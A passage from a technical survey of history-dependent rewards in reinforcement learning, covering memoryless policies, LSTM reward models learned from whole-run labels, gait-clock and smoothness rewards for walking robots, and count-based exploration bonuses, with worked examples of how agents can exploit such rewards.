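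A random policy that waits beside the zone and enters with a probability of 2.5 per cent at each step does better, with an average undiscounted return of about 20. In principle the agent could also keep time by following a winding path through the square, which can take 50 steps, but the noise would make this difficult.

In one example run of Moving, the agent stays still and lets the treasure zone pass over it. It earns 29, while runs that follow the zone earn 93 to 95. In Charger, the agent has to decide when to stop charging. Charging for 46 steps and then spending 48 in the treasure zone earns 0.92 × 48 = 44.2. The example runs that leave too early or too late earn 33.6 and 30.0.

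Key is different because a policy could solve it almost perfectly without memory. The starting zones are on the left and right, the key zone is at the bottom in the middle, and the treasure zone is directly above it. A policy can therefore go towards the key from either side, go up whenever it is in the middle, and stop in the treasure zone, without ever needing to take different actions in the same place.

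An agent can fail at this task because its value estimates cannot record whether it has collected the key. In the square, the agents learned with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of a move from the reward it brings and the estimated value of the next position. Suppose the agent has collected the key in recent runs and has learned that the treasure zone is worth 100. If the direct route takes five steps and the route past the key takes ten, the estimates are 95 for the direct route and 90 for the other. The agent goes straight to the treasure without the key and earns nothing. Its estimate for the treasure zone then falls, and it no longer has a reason to go there.

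The poor results therefore don't measure only the limits of memoryless policies. In *Commit to the Bit*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) note that researchers commonly design and analyse learning algorithms as if the agent saw the full state. Their algorithm, Committed Q-learning, looks for the best policy that uses only the current observation. They prove that it finds this policy in finite environments that meet a condition they call rewire-robustness. The proof doesn't directly cover the square, which has continuous coordinates. Still, a different algorithm might have narrowed the gap between the two groups of agents, at least in Key.

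### Learning a reward from labels on whole runs

The comparison with and without the hidden variable was a baseline for the main experiment, in which Early and colleagues learned the reward itself. A person who watches a run often judges it as a whole, and earlier events affect how they judge later ones. The researchers therefore assume that the total score of a run is

G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

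The rule δ updates the hidden state h at each step. In Key, h is 0 until the agent visits the key zone and 1 afterward. A reward machine has the same structure but a finite set of states, whereas h can be a vector of real numbers.

Each run in the training data has one label, its total score. The reward model is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a vector from one step to the next, followed by a small network that turns this vector into a reward at each step. The model adds up its rewards over the run, and training reduces the squared difference between that sum and the label. In the version that worked best, the small network also receives the current state and action directly, so the vector only has to carry information about the past. The researchers limited the vector to two numbers.

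When an agent trains with the learned reward, the LSTM updates its vector at each step, computes the reward from it, and passes the same vector to the policy as part of the observation. The reward therefore doesn't depend on a record the agent can't see.

For comparison, Early and colleagues trained a memoryless reward model that scores each step separately. The table gives each model's mean squared error on runs it hadn't seen in training.

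| Task | Return error: memoryless | Return error: best LSTM design | Reward error: memoryless | Reward error: best LSTM design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 | 0.605 | 0.217 | 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.24 | 5.307 | 0.068 | 0.026 |
| Key | 7.764 | 0.391 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Charger | 7.783 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander (returns divided by 100) | 2.297 | 0.501 | 7.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.37 × 10⁻⁵ |

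Judging by the square roots of the errors, the memoryless model's predicted return in Timer is typically wrong by about 11, and the LSTM's by less than 1. The memoryless model can't do much better because it has to give the treasure zone the same reward before and after step 50.

In Lunar Lander, the two models' reward errors are almost the same, even though the LSTM predicts returns much better. Another LSTM design predicts only the return so far and takes the reward for a step to be the change in that prediction. It had the lowest return error of any model in Lunar Lander, 0.416, but its reward error was 16 times the memoryless model's. The labels constrain only the total, so a model can get the total right while assigning it to the wrong steps. Agents trained with this design almost never earned anything for hovering.

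### When a learned summary beat the true variable

Agents trained with the best LSTM design performed almost as well as agents that had both the true reward and the true hidden variable, and outperformed them in Timer and Lunar Lander.

Early and colleagues suggest that the learned vector is easier for a policy to use than the true variable. In Timer, the true variable is a count of steps, while the learned vector moves along a curve whose points are further apart around step 50, when the reward changes sign. This spacing makes it easier for the policy to distinguish steps before the change from steps after it.

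In Lunar Lander, the learned reward also differs from the true one in helpful ways. It gives more reward for hovering in the upper half of the hover zone, where the lander is less likely to drop out of the bottom. It also gives small rewards on the way from the pad up to that zone and subtracts a little near the edges, where the run can end early. Agents trained on the learned reward earned around 200 from hovering, more than agents trained on the true reward.

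Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because the agents received the learned vector and the learned reward together. Giving agents the learned vector with the true reward would show how much the vector contributes on its own.

The setup also favoured the Lunar Lander result. Many of the ten reward models got stuck during training, so Early and colleagues kept the five with the smallest reward errors. Choosing them required the true reward for each step, which would not be available in a real application. The training runs came from agents that had already trained on the true reward. Early and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem backwards, but they wanted to test the models on purposeful behaviour rather than random movement.

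All the labels came from a formula instead of people. To imitate human error, the researchers randomly swapped some labels between runs. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels before the best LSTM design did as badly as the memoryless model with perfect labels. But people may also make systematic errors, such as preferring runs that look impressive, which random swaps don't imitate.

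### Which of these behaviours is exploitation?

The agents without the hidden variable trained on the true reward, so the written reward matched the designer's aim and left them nothing to exploit. If such an agent sits in the treasure zone without the key, it earns 0 and has failed at the task, like the robot that never makes coffee.

A learned reward can differ from the true one, as Early and colleagues found in Key. They fed the model a run in which the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there. The LSTM's vector gradually drifts from the region that means "no key" to the region that means "key", and the model starts to reward a run whose true return is 0.

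The researchers trace this to their data. They selected runs so that the agent reached the treasure with the key in half of them, but they didn't deliberately include runs where it spent a long time there without the key. Time in the treasure zone therefore became a sign of having the key. They suggest that adding such runs might have reduced the problem.

An agent that waited for the drift would be exploiting the reward. Waiting yields a higher return than fetching the key only if the drift takes less time than the detour, and the paper doesn't report any agent that learned to wait. Giving the policy the LSTM's vector wouldn't prevent the exploitation, because the policy and the reward would then share the same mistaken record, as with the faulty coffee sensor.

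A memoryless reward model would probably be easier to exploit in this task. It has to give the treasure zone some reward whether or not the agent has the key, so the agent could earn predicted reward immediately by going straight there. The researchers didn't train agents on that model.

### Comparing and rating whole runs

People find it hard to give a run an exact score, and Early and colleagues note that comparing two runs is easier. A common model of such choices gives the probability that a person prefers run A to run B as

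P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(G(B) − G(A))).

The reward model can learn from these choices by adjusting the rewards that add up to G. Developers of language models use both kinds of feedback, asking people either to label one complete response or to choose between two.

A reward model learned from comparisons between runs still needs history. Suppose the agent visits the key zone and then spends 40 steps in the treasure zone in run A, and visits the same positions in reverse order in run B. A is worth 40 and B is worth 0. A model that adds up scores for positions gives both runs the same total, so it predicts that people will choose each half the time, however many comparisons it learns from.

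If the model also scores actions, it can distinguish the runs by rewarding upward moves between the two zones, because A goes up and B comes down. But unless the model penalizes downward moves equally, the agent can collect this reward repeatedly by going up and down, just as the bicycle did by riding in circles. A hidden state that records the key fits the comparison without creating this loop.

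Feedback can also cover part of a run. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* considers cases where a single reward applies to a sequence of actions. In driving, the reward may depend on completing a manoeuvre. In a health programme that suggests exercise several times a day, it may depend on whether the person stays active throughout.

The hidden state may also lie in the person who gives the feedback. Psychologists have found that people looking back on an experience give extra weight to its best or worst moment and to its end, a pattern called the peak-end rule. Suppose a program plans seven-day holidays and learns from customers' ratings, each of which is the average of the scores for the best day and the last day. A holiday with seven days that each score 7 gets a rating of 7. A holiday with five days at 4, one at 10 and a final day at 9 gets 9.5, even though its daily scores add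 up to 39 instead of 49.

A reward model with a hidden state can learn this pattern accurately, and the program will then choose the second holiday. This is a success if the designer wants high ratings, but if the designer wants customers to have a good week, the program has exploited a bias in their memories. A more accurate model of their ratings makes this exploitation easier. Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should maximise a reward that includes such biases and leave the question to others, but they argue that the model has to represent the biases either way.

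### Training the memory and the policy together

In these experiments, the policy receives its memory from the reward model, but an agent in ordinary use may have to build its own. A common method is to train a summary of the past to predict what the agent will observe next. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains the summary directly to maximize reward, on the grounds that prediction is only an intermediate goal and may require remembering details that don't affect the return.

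The agent has a small set of memory states. At each step it draws a new memory state from a distribution ν, which depends on the previous memory state, the previous action and the current observation. It then draws an action from a distribution φ, which depends only on the new memory state. Training treats the choice of memory state like a second action. With Rₜ for the reward from step t to the end of the run, the gradient of the expected return is the average of

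Σₜ Rₜ × [∇ log ν(memory stateₜ) + ∇ log φ(actionₜ)].

Training makes memory updates and actions more likely if they tend to come before high rewards. The formula holds even when observations and rewards depend on the entire history, because the agent only needs to see the rewards, not know the rule behind them.

The paper proves a bound on the average squared gradient that shrinks towards zero roughly as 1/√K after K runs. The bound also grows with the run length to the power 3.5, so doubling the length requires 128 times as many runs to reach the same bound. When the gradient is zero, no small change to the policy improves the return to first order, but a different policy may still be better.

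In the corridor, suppose G gives a reward only after a visit to K, and the agent has two memory states. It picks between them at random, regardless of what has happened, and in both it steps left from M with probability 0.76. Changing only the memory updates doesn't affect the return, because the policy acts the same in both states. A small change to the policy alone doesn't raise the return either, because the memory carries no information about K and 0.76 is already the best probability without that information. The gradient is therefore zero at a return of 2.62, although the agent could get 4.51 by using its one bit of memory. Changing both together would raise the return, and random variation during training may lead the agent to do this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

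The experiments used five environments in which the current observation leaves something out:

- a maze with 11 locations but only 7 different observations
- a hallway where the agent sees only the walls next to it
- a patient whose hidden toxicity and resistance build up with treatment
- a machine with hidden wear
- a pole balanced on a cart, where the agent observes speeds but not positions

The method used three to eight memory states. Averaged over ten training runs of a million steps each, it performed better in all five environments than two methods that train the summary by prediction.

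These results support training memory for reward rather than for prediction. They don't show how much memory helps, because the comparison includes no memoryless policy. In addition, the hidden variables mostly affect how the environment behaves, whereas in Early's tasks they affected only the reward.

The experiments didn't test for exploitation, but the reward for treating the patient may be exploitable. At each step, the agent earns the patient's health minus the cost of treatment. The run ends with an extra 50 if health rises above 2, or a penalty of 50 if it falls below −1. Suppose the patient is just short of recovery. Curing them now earns about 52. If the agent can instead keep the patient short of recovery, with health minus cost at 1 per step for the full 200 steps, it earns 87 with γ = 0.99.

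Whether the agent can do this depends on how strong the simulated treatments are and how large a penalty they incur. If it can, remembering past treatments would help it keep the patient there, because toxicity and resistance depend on those treatments. The paper measures success in this environment by average reward per run, so such a policy would count as an improvement.

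## Walking robots: previous actions, foot timers and gait clocks

A typical policy for a walking robot reads the robot's sensors about 50 times a second and outputs a target angle for every joint, which a simple controller turns into motor torques. The main reward is for moving at the commanded speed and direction. Researchers usually add several other rewards that each depend on a small piece of the past.

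A robot can earn that reward with unwanted movements. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024), the two-legged robot Digit learned to jump along with both feet when it was rewarded only for matching the commanded velocity and orientation. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) reports that its four-legged robots often dragged a leg. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) describes policies that make joints tremble by using control signals too rapid for people or physical robots to produce.

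The usual remedies are three reward terms.

| Term | Typical formula | Behaviour it should prevent | What the policy needs to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-change penalty | −w‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² | trembling joints | its last action |
| Air-time bonus | time in the air − 0.4 s, at each touchdown | dragged feet, very short steps | how long each foot has been in the air |
| Clock reward | −(foot force) in the swing phase, −(foot speed) in the stance phase | hopping, dragged or idle feet | the phase of the clock |

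Here aₜ is the list of joint targets at step t, and ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² is the sum of their squared changes from the previous step. Each term becomes memoryless once the state includes the item in the last column, as with the single bit in the corridor, but many policies train without that item.

### The last action

Rudin and colleagues penalise changes between consecutive actions and include the previous action in the policy's observation. *SleepWalking* (2026) still does both. A small calculation shows how much observing the previous action helps.

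Suppose the ideal target for a joint jumps at random between +1 and −1 at every step, and the robot's loss at each step is the squared distance from that target plus the squared change from its last action. A policy that follows the target exactly has an average squared change of 2. The best policy that doesn't observe its last action outputs a third of the target, which gives an average loss of 0.667 per step and an average squared change of 0.22. The best policy that does observe it outputs 0.38 times the sum of the target and the last action, which lowers the loss to 0.618 and the squared change to 0.21. The penalty therefore removes about nine tenths of the squared change in either case, and the extra observation mainly helps the robot follow its target more closely.

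Experiments by Xie and colleagues are consistent with this. Their simulated human figure imitates recorded motions, and its policy doesn't receive its last action. With w = 1, the average squared change still fell from 0.0031 to 0.0015 in walking and from 0.053 to 0.005 in a table-tennis footwork drill. The test is imperfect because the joint speeds that the policy observes reveal part of the last action.

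Other parts of the training can undermine a penalty on jerky movement. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, and enforce its safety limits by ending runs at random when it exceeds them. If a violation has a probability δ of ending the run, it in effect multiplies the reward for that step by 1 − δ. Suppose a slightly jerky movement breaks no limit and has a penalty of −0.5, while a violent one has a penalty of −1 and δ = 0.8. The violent movement's penalty shrinks to −0.2, so this term now favours it. The team therefore replaces the penalty with a bounded positive reward for smooth movement, which multiplying by 1 − δ can only reduce.

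### A foot's time in the air

In van Marum's version of the air-time bonus, each time a foot touches down, the robot receives a reward equal to that foot's air time in seconds minus 0.4. A swing of 0.6 seconds earns 0.2, and a swing of 0.2 seconds loses 0.2. Rudin and colleagues use 0.5 seconds instead of 0.4, as does *BeamDojo* (2025).

Under van Marum's formula, a foot that slides along the ground earns 0 because it never touches down, while a foot that takes quick, short steps earns less than 0. The bonus discourages dragging only because long steps earn more. Rudin and colleagues used an air-time bonus and still saw dragged legs until they tuned the weights of the reward terms.

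The bonus doesn't discourage hopping either, because the robot earns as much for swinging both feet together as for swinging them in turn. To make the two-legged robot Cassie walk, Rudin and colleagues had to add a reward for standing on a single foot. Van Marum and colleagues found five separate changes that turned hopping into walking, including a gait clock and a different amount of exploration noise. They preferred a reward of 1 at each time step when exactly one foot is on the ground. The robot also gets this reward if exactly one foot was on the ground at any moment in the last 0.2 seconds, which allows both feet to touch the ground briefly.

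A robot could exploit this short memory by making quick hops and landing one foot just before the other. It would then have just one foot on the ground for a moment every 0.2 seconds, which is enough to collect the full reward. Van Marum and colleagues don't report such a gait, and they describe this reward as the most reliable of the five changes.

Other designers pay for air time throughout the swing. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) uses

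r = min(t_air, t_last, 0.75),

where t_air is how long the current swing has lasted and t_last is the air time of the previous swing foot. Because the reward grows during the swing, one swing of 0.6 seconds earns 0.18 in total, while two of 0.3 seconds earn 0.09. The extra piece of history, t_last, discourages limping. If the right foot swings for only 0.1 seconds, a left swing of 0.6 seconds earns 0.055 instead of 0.18.

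By itself, this formula would still reward standing on one leg. After one long swing, a robot could lift its other foot and earn 0.75 per second by keeping it raised, whereas alternating swings of 0.75 seconds would earn half that on average. The reward for following the commanded speed has to outweigh the difference. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) uses a lower cap of 0.4 and gives the reward only while the robot has a command to move and is standing on exactly one foot.

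Rudin's policy doesn't observe a foot timer. It can estimate the time from the leg's posture, since a long step usually ends with the leg further forward, but swings of different durations can end in the same posture. Van Marum's policy is a recurrent network (an LSTM), so it can track the time itself. Missing the timer is probably a mild handicap, because a robot can take regular long steps even if its policy can't determine the reward for each one. Missing the bit is a similarly mild handicap in the corridor when the checkpoint gives its reward only once.

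Rudin and colleagues changed their training to correct for another hidden timer. Their runs stop after 20 seconds, but neither the policy nor the network that estimates its future reward observes the time, so neither can predict the end. When a run times out, they add an estimate of the reward the robot would have earned by continuing. This change raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

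### Rewards tied to a clock

The clock rewards in use today go back to Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*. They wanted to specify a gait without recording an example of it. Their clock φ runs from 0 to 1 and starts again, and the reward is

R(s, φ) = β + Σᵢ cᵢ · Iᵢ(φ) · qᵢ(s).

β is a constant. Each qᵢ measures the force on a foot or the foot's speed, Iᵢ is 1 while the relevant phase is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is −1 for something the robot should avoid. During a foot's swing phase the reward penalises force, so the foot should be off the ground. During its stance phase it penalises speed, so the foot should stay planted. The researchers let the phase boundaries vary at random and use the average reward, which smooths the change from one phase to the next.

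The gait depends on the offset between the two feet's clocks. An offset of half a cycle gives walking or running, and no offset gives hopping. Suppose the clocks are set for walking, and the reward subtracts up to 1 for force on a foot during its swing phase and up to 1 for its speed during its stance phase. A robot that hops in time with the left foot's clock avoids the left foot's penalties, but its right foot carries weight when it should swing and moves when it should be planted. A dragged foot incurs penalties in both phases. A foot held in the air incurs a penalty in the stance phase because it moves with the body.

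Siekmann and colleagues point out that the policy has to receive information about the clock, or the reward for the same movement would change over time for no visible reason. They provide the share of the cycle that each phase takes up, and two clock inputs:

sin(2π(φ + θ_left)/L) and sin(2π(φ + θ_right)/L),

where θ_left and θ_right are the offsets and the formula counts time in steps, with L steps in a cycle.

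For walking, the two sine inputs don't fully determine the phase. The second is always the negative of the first, so it adds no information, and a sine has the same value one tenth of the way through the cycle as four tenths of the way through. The foot may have just left the ground at the first of these points and be about to land at the second. Siekmann's policy is an LSTM, so its recurrent state can record whether the sine was rising or falling. A policy without memory would also need a cosine input.

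The method produced walking, running, hopping and skipping, and Siekmann and colleagues tested gaits on the real robot Cassie, including outdoors. Training one policy for several gaits was harder. When the clock was set for hopping, such policies often stuttered or walked unevenly, although they had the right clock and a memory. They therefore added a cost for the distance between the feet that applies only when the two clocks nearly coincide.

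Later designs differ on whether the reward should require both feet to be on the ground when the robot stands still. *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) rewards a foot for touching the ground when the clock schedules contact, and requires both feet to be down when the commanded speed is close to zero. Van Marum and colleagues avoid rewarding contact with both feet during standing, because a robot may have to step to stay upright when pushed.

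### When the policy can't see the clock

*Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* (Zhang, Heim and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the corridor's four combinations on a walking robot. The researchers gave each leg of a simulated four-legged robot its own clock, with a phase φ from 0 to 2π, and added the reward −F sin φ, where F is the force between the foot and the ground. Contact lowers the reward in the first half of the cycle and raises it in the second. They then switched on and off this reward, the policy's access to the phase, and the feedback that lets the ground force shift the clock. They trained ten policies for each distinct combination.

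In a balanced gait, each leg carries a quarter of the weight on average. Only the policies that had the history-dependent reward and also observed the phase came close to this. The others, including those with only the reward or only the observation, often walked on two or three legs and dragged the remaining feet or held them in the air. The idle leg differed between training runs.

When Zhang and colleagues pushed robots running at 3 metres per second, the phase reward improved stability more than seeing the phase did, and it helped even policies that couldn't see the phase. They suggest that the reward appears random without the phase but still discourages dragging and rapid tapping of the feet.

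That explanation fails when the feedback link is off. The phase then starts at random and doesn't depend on anything the robot does, so the average of −F sin φ is zero for every policy, including one that drags its feet. Any benefit would have to come from the noise the term adds to training, or from an implementation detail such as a lower limit on the total reward. With the link on, a foot's contacts shift its clock, so the robot's posture contains some information about the phase, and the explanation could be right.

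The link also lets the policy influence the record that determines its reward. If the robot could stop all four clocks in the second half of the cycle, it could earn the phase reward by standing still. For commanded forward speeds above 0.5 metres per second, the clock follows

dφ/dt = 2π(ω − F cos φ),

where ω is more than 2 and F is at most 1. Each clock therefore always advances by more than one cycle per second, and the robot can't stop it. At lower speeds the researchers chose other values, which allow the clocks to stop so that the robot can stand.

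### What happens without smoothness penalties

In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the smoothness penalties used in training a simulated 80-kilogram humanoid to imitate recorded human motions. They tested the humanoid on ordinary motions and on a harder set. Action rate is the average squared change between actions, and action jerk measures how abruptly that change varies.

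| Where training enforces smoothness | Success, ordinary | Success, hard | Action rate | Action jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Nowhere | 99.46% | 95.33% | 1.46 | 2.01 |
| CAPS loss | 98.75% | 93.30% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAPS loss | 98.95% | 93.39% | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Without penalties on action changes and on effort, such as torque, the robot imitated the motions better but trembled more. The share of action variation at 8 to 25 cycles per second rose from 0.9 to 6.3 per cent, and rapid variation increased in 4,309 of 4,319 recordings. Because the researchers removed both kinds of penalty together, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the action-change penalty.

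CAPS and Grad-CAPS leave the reward alone and add a loss to the training objective. CAPS penalises differences between consecutive outputs of the policy, and Grad-CAPS penalises changes in those differences:

½‖μₜ₊₁ − 2μₜ + μₜ₋₁‖²,

where μₜ is the policy's output before training adds exploration noise. Consider a joint whose targets are 0, 1, 2, 3 and another whose targets are 0, 1, 0, 1. Both change by 1 at every step, so an action-change penalty treats a fast kick and a tremble alike. Grad-CAPS gives the steady movement no penalty and the tremble a penalty of 2 per step. This may be why it restored nearly all the smoothness while keeping about half of the improvement in success.

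The losses cover only two or three steps, and Jiang and colleagues found that a slow sway remained even when they increased the weights. At 50 actions per second, a sway of one cycle every two seconds has a squared change about 350 times smaller than a tremble of the same size at ten cycles per second. With Grad-CAPS, the ratio is about 120,000.

The trembling also partly returned in the final controller. The researchers combined several trained policies into one, then trained it further with a reward that had no smoothness penalties, and its action rate rose from 0.66 to 1.03. They don't report systematic tests on a real robot.

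### Limiting how sharply the policy reacts

Xie and colleagues remove the past from the remedy altogether. They argue that trembling comes from policies that respond too strongly to small changes in their input. If J is the matrix of derivatives of each action with respect to each part of the robot's state (the Jacobian), then

aₜ − aₜ₋₁ ≈ J(sₜ − sₜ₋₁) + the change that the reference motion requires.

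They therefore add a penalty of 10‖J‖² to the training loss, where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared derivatives. This reduces the effect of sensor errors on the action but still lets the action change quickly as the reference motion moves on. Computing the penalty requires only the current state, so the policy needs no record of its last action.

Computing J, the Jacobian of the action with respect to the state s, is slow for an ordinary network. A Linear Policy Net avoids this with a network that takes only the reference motion as input and outputs a matrix K and a vector k. The action is Ks + k plus the reference joint angles, so J is K.

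The table compares this remedy with action-change penalties of different weights. Each cell gives the average squared action change, followed by the share of the signal's energy above ten cycles per second. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Walking | Backflip | Footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0031 / 8.8% | 0.148 / 26.6% | 0.053 / 27.1% |
| Action-change penalty, w = 0.01 | 0.0032 / 9.2% | 0.068 / 11.8% | 0.018 / 13.6% |
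| Action-change penalty, w = 0.1 | 0.0025 / 5.5% | 0.031 / 2.8% | 0.010 / 2.0% |
| Action-change penalty, w = 1 | 0.0015 / 1.5% | failed to learn | 0.005 / 0.5% |
| Lipschitz penalty | 0.0040 / 9.5% | 0.195 / 33.5% | 0.036 / 21.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 0.0014 / 2.1% | 0.042 / 4.0% | 0.014 / 5.6% |
| Jacobian penalty, Linear Policy Net | 0.0016 / 0.9% | 0.061 / 8.7% | 0.009 / 1.3% |

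With its best weight, the action-change penalty gave results at least as smooth as the Linear Policy Net's on the backflip and the footwork drill, but that weight differed between tasks. The heaviest penalty worked well for walking and footwork but prevented the figure from learning the backflip. The Jacobian penalty used the same weight for every task. Training an ordinary network with the Jacobian penalty took almost twice as many rounds, each about 1.5 times as long. The Linear Policy Net learned fastest.

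The Lipschitz penalty, an earlier method, limits the policy's sensitivity only in the direction of the action sampled during training. Xie and colleagues gave it the same weight as their own penalty, so a different weight might have improved its results.

In the corridor, exploitation meant unwanted behaviour that earned more of the written reward. Trembling doesn't always fit that definition. In walking and footwork, Xie's policies with the heaviest action-change penalty imitated the motion better than those with no penalty, so trembling wasn't earning the unpenalised policies extra imitation reward. Xie and colleagues suggest that policies tremble because training fits them to some of the random noise added to their actions for exploration. Jiang's humanoid performed better without the penalties, but part of that improvement remained when Grad-CAPS removed most of the trembling, and the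 missing effort penalties may also have helped.

### Longer observation histories

*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) compares policies that receive the last one, two, three, five or seven observations. Adding the second observation brought most of the improvement, and longer histories added little or nothing. Past observations help the policy infer facts about the robot that its sensors don't measure directly.

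*Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) tests much longer histories on a running two-legged robot. Learning improved as the history grew from one to three seconds, and levelled off at four. The paper recommends a fairly short history, such as two seconds, for more stable training. By contrast, Rudin and colleagues tried several kinds of memory to make up for missing information about their robot's motors, but none improved the final performance.

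None of these three comparisons isolates the effect of memory on exploitation. They measure learning or performance, and a higher return could come from better walking or a more effective exploit. Zhang's experiment records dragged and idle feet, but it withholds a clock phase rather than past observations, and its policies always receive their previous actions. A direct test would keep the action-change penalty fixed, remove only the last action from the observation, and measure the trembling.

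## Exploration bonuses that pay for new places

An exploration bonus rewards an agent for reaching places or situations it has rarely seen, whereas the rewards discussed so far all concern the task. The bonus therefore depends on history by design. It helps when the task gives no reward until the agent has done everything right. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, trained agents on DoorKey, the grid where the agent needs a key to open a door. In two of their three settings, agents without a bonus still used about 635 of the 640 steps allowed per run after 10 million training steps. Agents that also earned a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a state learned to reach the goal.

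A bonus also changes the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a persistent bonus can keep the agent exploring states it has already learned well.

### Lifetime and episodic counts

A lifetime bonus depends on the agent's visits during all of training, and an episodic bonus depends on its visits in the current run. Suppose a room gives a lifetime bonus of 1/√N on the Nth entry. If the agent has already entered it 24 times, the next two entries earn 0.2 and 0.196. The bonus shrinks so slowly with each entry that the agent can collect it repeatedly within a run by stepping in and out of the doorway.

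An episodic bonus falls much faster within a run, but it resets at the start of every run, so it never fades permanently. If K in the corridor gives 1/n on the nth entry in a run and G still gives 5, the best plan is to enter K twice, for a return of 5.52, compared with 5.51 for entering it once.

Neither kind of count helps if the software counts the wrong thing. Suppose K contains a screen that shows a new random picture each time the agent enters, and the software counts pictures instead of cells. Every entry then counts as the first, so shuttling forever again has a return of 10.26. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

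Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that a bonus can even favour noise over information. In their example, an alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between learning whether the alarm will ever ring, which turns off a display of random digits and colours, and keeping the display. Each of the four possible observations earns a bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times it has already occurred in the run. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every optimal policy keeps the display. By a rough calculation, the agent earns a total bonus of about 30 over 100 steps with the display and about 20 without it.

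The agent already knows the probabilities behind the display, so watching it teaches the agent nothing about its environment. If the agent is rewarded for changes in its beliefs about the environment, it therefore gets no reward for watching this noise. Viteri and colleagues prove that every strict improvement in exploration increases the undiscounted total of these rewards if the agent considers finitely many possible environments and gives each a positive probability.

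To respond fully to an episodic bonus, the policy needs a record of where the agent has already been in the run. For a first-visit bonus, the record takes one bit per place, so twenty places give about a million possible records. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer and Romoff, 2023) gives the policy the visit counts or other statistics that determine the bonus, and reports better performance for several kinds of bonus.

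### Even coverage on average or in a single run

Instead of setting a bonus for each visit, a designer can reward even coverage directly. If d(s) is the share of steps the agent spends in state s, the entropy

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

is higher when the visits are more evenly spread. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, distinguish two goals. One averages d over many runs and then takes the entropy. The other takes the entropy of each run and then averages the results.

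A memoryless policy is enough for the first goal because, as in the corridor, it can match the average visits of any policy with memory, though it may have to randomize its actions and take the time into account. For the second goal, a policy with memory can do strictly better.

Suppose an agent starts in a middle room with one room on each side. It enters a side room, returns, and enters a side room again. A policy that remembers the first side room can choose the other one next, so the room visits in every run have an entropy of 1.5 bits. A memoryless policy that chooses sides at random enters the same room twice in half of its runs. Those runs have an entropy of 1 bit, so its average is 1.25 bits. Averaged over many runs, however, both policies spend half their time in the middle room and a quarter in each side room.

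A policy whose only input is the time could also solve this example by going left first and right second. This plan becomes less reliable if the agent sometimes enters the wrong room. The results below assume a 20 per cent chance of such an error on each attempt.

| Policy | Runs that visit both side rooms | Average entropy of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, chooses at random | 50% | 1.25 bits |
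| Knows the time: left, then right | 68% | 1.34 bits |
| Remembers the first side room | 80% | 1.40 bits |

Mutti and colleagues prove that a policy with memory does strictly better whenever the best memoryless policy has to act at random, because the memoryless policy has no record of where it has already been. They also computed optimal policies for two small problems. In a three-state version of the rooms with nine steps, the policy with memory always achieved the most even coverage possible, while the memoryless one often didn't. In River Swim, where the far state is hard to reach, both policies reached it equally well, but only the policy with memory then balanced its visits to the other states.

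Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If each possible history becomes a state, a problem with three states and nine steps has up to 19,683 histories, and one with 100 states and 100 steps has up to 10²⁰⁰.

They suggest four approximations but don't test them:

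- The policy can use only the last few states. Two are enough in the three-state example, but in River Swim anything short of the full history loses some coverage.
- It can keep a fading record of visits. At each step, every state's score is multiplied by a number λ below 1, and the current state's score rises by 1.
- A recurrent network can learn its own summary of the history.
- The agent can simulate possible futures before each action, if it has a simulator or a good model of the environment.

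With λ = 0.5, an agent that returns to the middle room after visiting the left one has a score of 0.5 for the left room and 0 for the right, which is enough for it to choose correctly.

### Taking the bonus back

In DoorKey, Forbes and colleagues found a simple way to exploit the count bonus, which is to stand still or turn on the spot. If the agent has visited its current tile n times, one more step there earns α/(n + 1) and delays the goal's reward of 1. By their formula, waiting is worthwhile if

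α/(n + 1) > 1 − γ.

The agent gains by waiting three extra steps on each new tile when α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, but it never gains by waiting when α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99.

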